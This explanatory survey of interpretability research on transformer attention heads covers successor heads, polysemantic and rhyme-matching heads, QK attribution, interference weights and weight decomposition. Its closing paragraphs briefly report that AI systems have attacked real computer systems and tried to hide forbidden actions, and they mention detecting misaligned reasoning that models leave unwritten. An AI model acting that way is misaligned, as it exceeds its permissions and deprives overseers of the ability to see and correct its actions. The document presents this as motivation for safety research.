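A head can have functions outside the task researchers used to find it, even if they understand its output. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens they tested, attending to a token raised the logit of its successor above those of all other members of the series. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Attention plots can't distinguish successor heads from copying heads, because both may attend to "Monday".

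The team then examined what the strongest successor head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model does in ordinary text. They removed the head's direct effect on each prediction in 128 random passages. Succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's total reduction in loss, and another 28.7 percent fitted none of their categories. The rest came from completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and favouring later items in a series other than the immediate successor. In one acronym case, the head attended to "Defense" when the next token was "OSD".

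This last behaviour may not be a separate function. Gould and colleagues found that the head's OV circuit generally favours higher items over lower ones, so attending to "first" raises the logits of both "second" and "third". Acronyms are harder to explain as a form of counting. Either way, a test using only days, months and numbers would have missed most of what the head contributes.

The choice of text can hide a head's function. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that shows varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost only to the first token on Wikipedia text. Someone who examined it only on Wikipedia text would think it was idle.

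### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic built a tool that displays a head's attention patterns across a broad range of text. It can also break an attention score down into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent recognisable properties of the text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. With each successive head, the attention pattern was a worse guide to what the head was doing.

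#### A head that matches rhymes

The first head looked like an ordinary induction head in some places. In one text, it attended from the second "I'm" to the token after the first "I'm". But in a poem it attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

This happened because the query at "gleam" contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, which matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The matching was fuzzy, but the OV circuit worked as it does in literal induction, reading a line break and making a line break more likely.

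This head is a good example of what the 2022 hypothesis proposed for large models. As in the two-layer circuit, the key contains information about what came before the attended token, but that information is about sound rather than the exact token. One head and one closely analysed example don't show how much of in-context learning works this way. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match opposites, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, and words across languages.

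#### A head with three jobs

Researchers had previously studied the second head for its role in line breaking. This early-layer head helps compute the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, it also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and between the parts of years, such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776".

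To check whether these behaviours were separate, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed distinct clusters for the three behaviours, which accounted for most of the examples the team saw. A head with several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. This head is a clearer case than the successor head, whose functions could overlap in a single prediction.

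Clusters are only suggestive, since the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one of the jobs and check whether together they reproduce the original head. Nobody has done this for the line-width head.

Later layers need other neurons to distinguish the meanings of a polysemantic MLP neuron, because it always writes in the same direction. But a polysemantic head can write in many directions, so later layers could distinguish its jobs using its output alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this head works that way or shares its jobs with other heads.

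Even the job with the simplest description had an unexpected limit. The patterns and the features both suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, since the model splits them all the same way. But when the team tested each of these years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off.

#### A head that selects more than answers

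Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had studied the third head on multiple-choice questions and found that it attends to the correct answer and copies the answer's label. But none of the texts that activated the head most strongly in the wider sample were multiple-choice questions.

On those texts, the attention patterns gave only a vague idea of the head's function, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. The features were more informative. In several examples, the query contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce a certain kind of content, and the key contained a feature marking the relevant content. The examples were multiple-choice questions, sentiment-classification code and a two-speaker dialogue. In each case, the OV circuit copied the attended content.

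These examples used entirely different features, so the head might have many behaviours that only look alike. Luger and colleagues tested this by passing features through the head's key weights. The feature for "correct answer" ended up close to other features that mark relevant content, though they were almost perpendicular in the residual stream. The same happened with the queries. In the line-width head, by contrast, the closest neighbours of a feature for years were all about years.

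The team's best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, and the evidence covers only a handful of examples. It is also hard to say what would count against their description, because "relevant content" could fit almost anything that a copying head attends to.

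#### A head that finds the odd one out

The fourth head attends mostly between the names of places, and sometimes of people and teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head responds to things that don't belong together. The researchers then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of them was not. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

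The head's weights are consistent with this result. Luger and colleagues measured the similarity between the queries for countries and the keys for cities, after subtracting the averages, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's query and key weights are applied, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17. The head therefore reverses an association that the model already has, which pushes attention away from the matching cities and leaves more for the foreign city.

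On ordinary text, however, the rule was hard to recognise. Some examples contained no places, and in others the head linked places in the same region. In one text, the head put a weight of 0.87 on attention from "Ivory", the first part of "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in an unrelated phrase about having had a real laugh.

The text was about a trip to Zambia. The team found that an earlier head had attended from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambia-related features at "a". The later head read these features in its key at "a" through K-composition, as in the induction circuit, so the word "a" doesn't explain the attention by itself.

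To test this, the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries | 0.27 (median) |

Most foreign countries attended to "a" more than Zambia did, as the rule predicts. But a median of 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". This case also differs from the test sentences, where the country attended to a city that didn't fit, because here the country itself doesn't fit. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places. Their analysis of this head is mainly about where it attends, so its effect on the model's predictions is less clear.

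### What attention patterns are still good for

Attention patterns are still a quick way to find heads worth studying. For example, the induction score is the 2022 prefix-matching score measured on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. It requires only the attention weights, so researchers can rank every head in a model and examine the top few.

In June 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia made this possible for 37 open models with more than 36,000 heads in total. Lin and Chanin (2026) demonstrate it in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model with 192 heads. They sorted the heads by induction score and looked at how one of them handled repeated species names. At each piece of a repeated name, the head attended to the token that had followed the same piece earlier.

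A head with a high score may not copy, since an anti-copying head could score just as well. A low score doesn't rule out induction either, because the score counts only identical tokens. It misses the link between "gleam" and "dream", for example, and Luger and colleagues found that it didn't track the fuzzier induction of later layers.

Attention patterns can also help rule out sources of information, since a head with no weight on a position takes nothing directly from it. Information from that position may still arrive indirectly, as it did from "chikumbuso" through "a" to "Ivory".

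Anthropic's *headvis* release lets researchers apply the same tool to other models. It includes the display code and describes how to supply the data. The code excludes the first position when finding a head's strongest attention, presumably because attention sinks would otherwise dominate the results. Computing patterns and scores requires only the model and some text. Breaking an attention score down into features also requires a dictionary of the model's features, which users have to train if none exists.

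## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku used attribution graphs to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its connections show how much one feature contributes directly to another or to a logit. The researchers simplified the calculation by holding the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values, so the graph could show that a head had moved information from one token to another, but not why the head had attended to the source token.

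With its attention pattern fixed, the graph would not explain why an induction head attends where it does. In the sequence A B C A, the graph would contain a path from B to the prediction. It would omit the previous-token head's contribution, because that head helps only by changing the induction head's keys, which have no effect once the pattern is fixed.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

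Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to fill this gap. They started from the usual attention score, xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ. With a dictionary of features, researchers can write each residual stream vector as a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by how active that feature is:

xᵢ ≈ Σₘ aₘdₘ and xⱼ ≈ Σₙ bₙdₙ

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is held fixed. Putting the sums into the formula therefore gives one term for every pair of features:

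score(i, j) ≈ Σₘ Σₙ aₘbₙ(dₘᵀQᵀKdₙ)

The head's weights set the part in brackets, which is a fixed number for each pair of features, while the activities a and b depend on the text. The four-term score in the two-layer model came from the same step, applied to a token embedding and an earlier head's output instead of features.

Suppose a model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, with two active features at the current position and two at the correct option:

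| Query feature (activity) | Key feature (activity) | Weight of the pair | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to answer (2) | Correct answer (3) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| About to answer (2) | Option label (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opening bracket (1) | Correct answer (3) | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Opening bracket (1) | Option label (1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The correct option scores 7.0. At a wrong option, the "correct answer" feature is inactive, so only the two label terms remain and the score is 1.6. If the head attends only to the correct option and three wrong ones, the correct one gets 98.7 percent of the attention. The label terms are the same at all four options, so they can't explain why the head attends more to one of them.

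Kamath and colleagues found this kind of interaction in the answer-selection head, and they added such interactions to their attribution graphs. On multiple-choice questions, a query feature for being about to answer matched a key feature for "correct answer". In this example, the match explains why the head attends to the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct. The "correct answer" feature was already present at the option, so earlier layers must have identified the answer.

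Real cases have many more terms. With 100 active features at each position, a single score is a sum of 10,000 contributions. The dictionary that Luger and colleagues used for their four heads has 10 million features. Anything the dictionary fails to capture also stays unexplained.

Other researchers look for a small set of relevant directions instead. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes and a head later uses to compute where to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small subspaces within a head's queries and keys and splits attention scores between them. It applies this method to two language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for features that mark semantic categories and features that bind related items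 in a text.

#### A score is not yet an attention weight

All of these methods explain scores, but softmax makes the attention each position gets depend on the other positions' scores too. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 6, token B a score of 3 and one other token a score of 0. B then gets about 5 percent of the attention. If A is missing, B gets about 95 percent, although its score and every term in that score are unchanged. A head could use this to attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal such a rule, and they don't know how often heads use one.

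An attribution also applies only to the text it came from, so the attributions for the line-width head did not show its cut-off at 1986.

### Interference between weights

A rule that holds for all texts would have to come from the weights. Researchers can multiply a model's matrices together to get the direct effect of each feature on every other, called a virtual weight. Luger and colleagues used these to compare the features that the answer-selection head treats alike. But a large virtual weight may have no function.

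This happens because the features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. A table of direct effects between 4,096 input tokens and 4,096 output tokens has almost 17 million entries. If the effects have to pass through 256 dimensions, about 2 million numbers determine the whole table, so training can't set every entry independently. Strengthening a useful connection also changes others that are useless or harmful, which researchers call interference weights.

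Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. To make the MLP layer easier to read, they replaced it with a transcoder, a substitute network trained to give the same output using more features, only a few of which are active at once. The model had about 331 million connections when written as virtual weights.

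For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. The attention layer favours "ely" and the MLP layer favours "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation with a fairly high score from every path.

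Turner and colleagues measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Varₚ(a)

Here the vector a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of these additions, weighted by the model's output probabilities p. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.01 percent, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 30 percent. Their effectiveness on that text is about 0.00045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows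 "IN" more often.

Some large weights were informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights predicted parts of Chinese characters. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but lower-ranked weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Weights in the QK circuits showed the same pattern, though their effects were generally smaller.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15 percent still amounts to about 50 million connections, many more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of finding the harmful ones wouldn't reduce the number by much. Using a less strict standard, Turner and colleagues estimate that only 2.4 percent of the weights, or about 8 million,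 provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, though removing the rest all at once could have effects that this estimate misses.

This is unusually direct evidence of interference in a trained language model, because the inputs and outputs in the "IN" example are ordinary tokens and don't depend on how well the transcoder works. It also supports analyzing one text at a time, as QK attribution does, because this excludes connections between features that are never active together. Turner and colleagues suspect that reading the whole model would require describing it in different units, not just better filtering.

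### Units other than heads

Nobody knows what units attention should be divided into. Luger and colleagues use the term "attentional feature" for a hypothetical unit that is like a head but has only one function. They expect a good method to divide their line-width head into three such units, for line breaks, long words and years, and to leave the answer-selection head as a single unit.

Some units might also be spread over several heads, so that a behaviour becomes clear only when researchers look at those heads together. This is called attention superposition. For instance, ten heads might each give 5 percent of their attention to the same token and together move a useful amount of information from it. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. The heads that help with line breaking work together, but they are not an example because each can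 be understood by itself. Small artificial models do develop forms of attention superposition, but it is unclear whether heads in real language models do.

A third difficulty would remain even with the right units. An MLP neuron writes in a single direction, so researchers can describe it by saying when it is active and what it writes. A matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction has rank one, but heads usually have a much higher rank. To copy any token, for example, an induction head needs an OV circuit that can write a different direction for each token. Luger and colleagues hope that most attentional features have a rank between 2 and 6, a range researchers have some experience with, but some features may need nearly the full rank of a head.

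#### Three ways to rebuild the layer

Several methods replace an attention layer with a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Attention-output autoencoders rewrite the layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions. They are applied after the attention step, so they can show what the layer produced but not where it attended.

Multi-token transcoders learn features at the attended position and move each one using its own mixture of the model's recorded attention patterns. Suppose a feature's mixture is 70 percent one head's pattern and 30 percent another's. If those heads give a token weights of 0.9 and 0.5, the feature moves from that token with a weight of 0.78. A single feature can therefore combine several heads, but this method doesn't explain why the heads attend where they do.

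Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of features. These circuits offer an explanation of where to attend, but the original model may compute this differently. The new circuits also have full rank, which makes them as hard to interpret as those of ordinary heads.

In all three methods, each unit writes in only one direction. This helps to separate a head's unrelated jobs and to join contributions from different heads, but it works badly for induction. A unit that helps copy "Lovelace" always writes the same thing, so copying "Byron" needs another unit, and the methods split the simple rule "copy what came next" into a long list of special cases. Luger and colleagues argue that such behaviours might be easier to understand whole.

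#### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the model's own weights instead of building a substitute layer. The method, mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, plus a correction term that makes the sum exact. Training favours decompositions that need only a few subcomponents for any given text.

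The hard part is deciding which subcomponents are needed. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so they seem unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents can be removed in any combination, fully or partially. They can't try every combination, so they search for the ones that change the output most. This test is stricter than the one in an earlier version of the method, which removed subcomponents at random.

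Attention scores then split into contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents, much as QK attribution splits them into contributions from pairs of features. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the subcomponents typically spanned several heads. One pair detected "it" together with certain linking verbs, as part of distinguishing different uses of "it" and "there". Other pairs contributed to previous-token attention, which was also spread across heads.

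| Method | Where the attention comes from | What happens to induction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoders | The model's own patterns, unexplained | Copying splits into many units |
| Multi-token transcoders | Mixtures of the model's own patterns, unexplained | Copying splits into many units |
| Low-rank sparse attention | Newly learned QK circuits | Copying splits into many units |
| Parameter decomposition | Pairs of pieces of the model's own weights | An earlier version found the induction heads in a model trained on a toy task |

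Parameter decomposition probably comes closest to describing what the model itself computes, because it keeps the original architecture and weights. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to edit by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. The problem of rank remains, because copying still needs many rank-one pieces. A separate step can group these pieces, but they rarely used it because most pieces were readable individually. Turner and colleagues also expect interference between subcomponents.

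The results on heads don't clearly settle whether attention superposition exists. A single component of the weights can span several heads even if each head clearly shows the behaviour, as can happen with previous-token heads. The model is also very small by current standards.

### Whether decomposition should come first

In October 2026, Cammarata, another Goodfire researcher, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to think it must decompose networks before studying them. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose neurons had helped convince researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. With some ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the difficulty of interpreting the original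 neurons on flaws in the architecture and weak tools.

Cammarata also studied language models, and a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 percent of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative activity was counted separately. Many functions that seemed unrelated had developed from one another. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

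The essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *Media Monitor* also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated it from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they removed the neurons and used the descriptions to simulate their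 strong activations token by token. This reversed 73 percent of the damage that such a simulation could at most reverse.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports similar results from looking at what neurons write. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the evangelist. It adds "John" in both cases, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

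These are good reasons to reconsider MLP neurons, but they don't show that attention heads, which have higher rank, are equally readable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who worked on the parameter decomposition with Bushnaq, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Heads read from the residual stream, so superposition there would still affect them.

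Readable neurons could still help explain attention. The algebra of QK attribution works for any set of components that sum to the residual stream, so researchers could split an attention score into contributions from pairs of neurons instead of pairs of learned features. They would need another way to describe what earlier heads wrote to the stream.

Some of the groups that did this work have since changed their goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Nanda, Chughtai and McDougall, who had led studies of grokking, group operations and copy suppression respectively, co-wrote the post.

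Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more emphasis on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

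Lindsey, who also worked on QK attribution, gives mostly practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text may miss more of that reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these actions. These reasons make the work more urgent, but they aren't evidence that a full account of attention is impossible.
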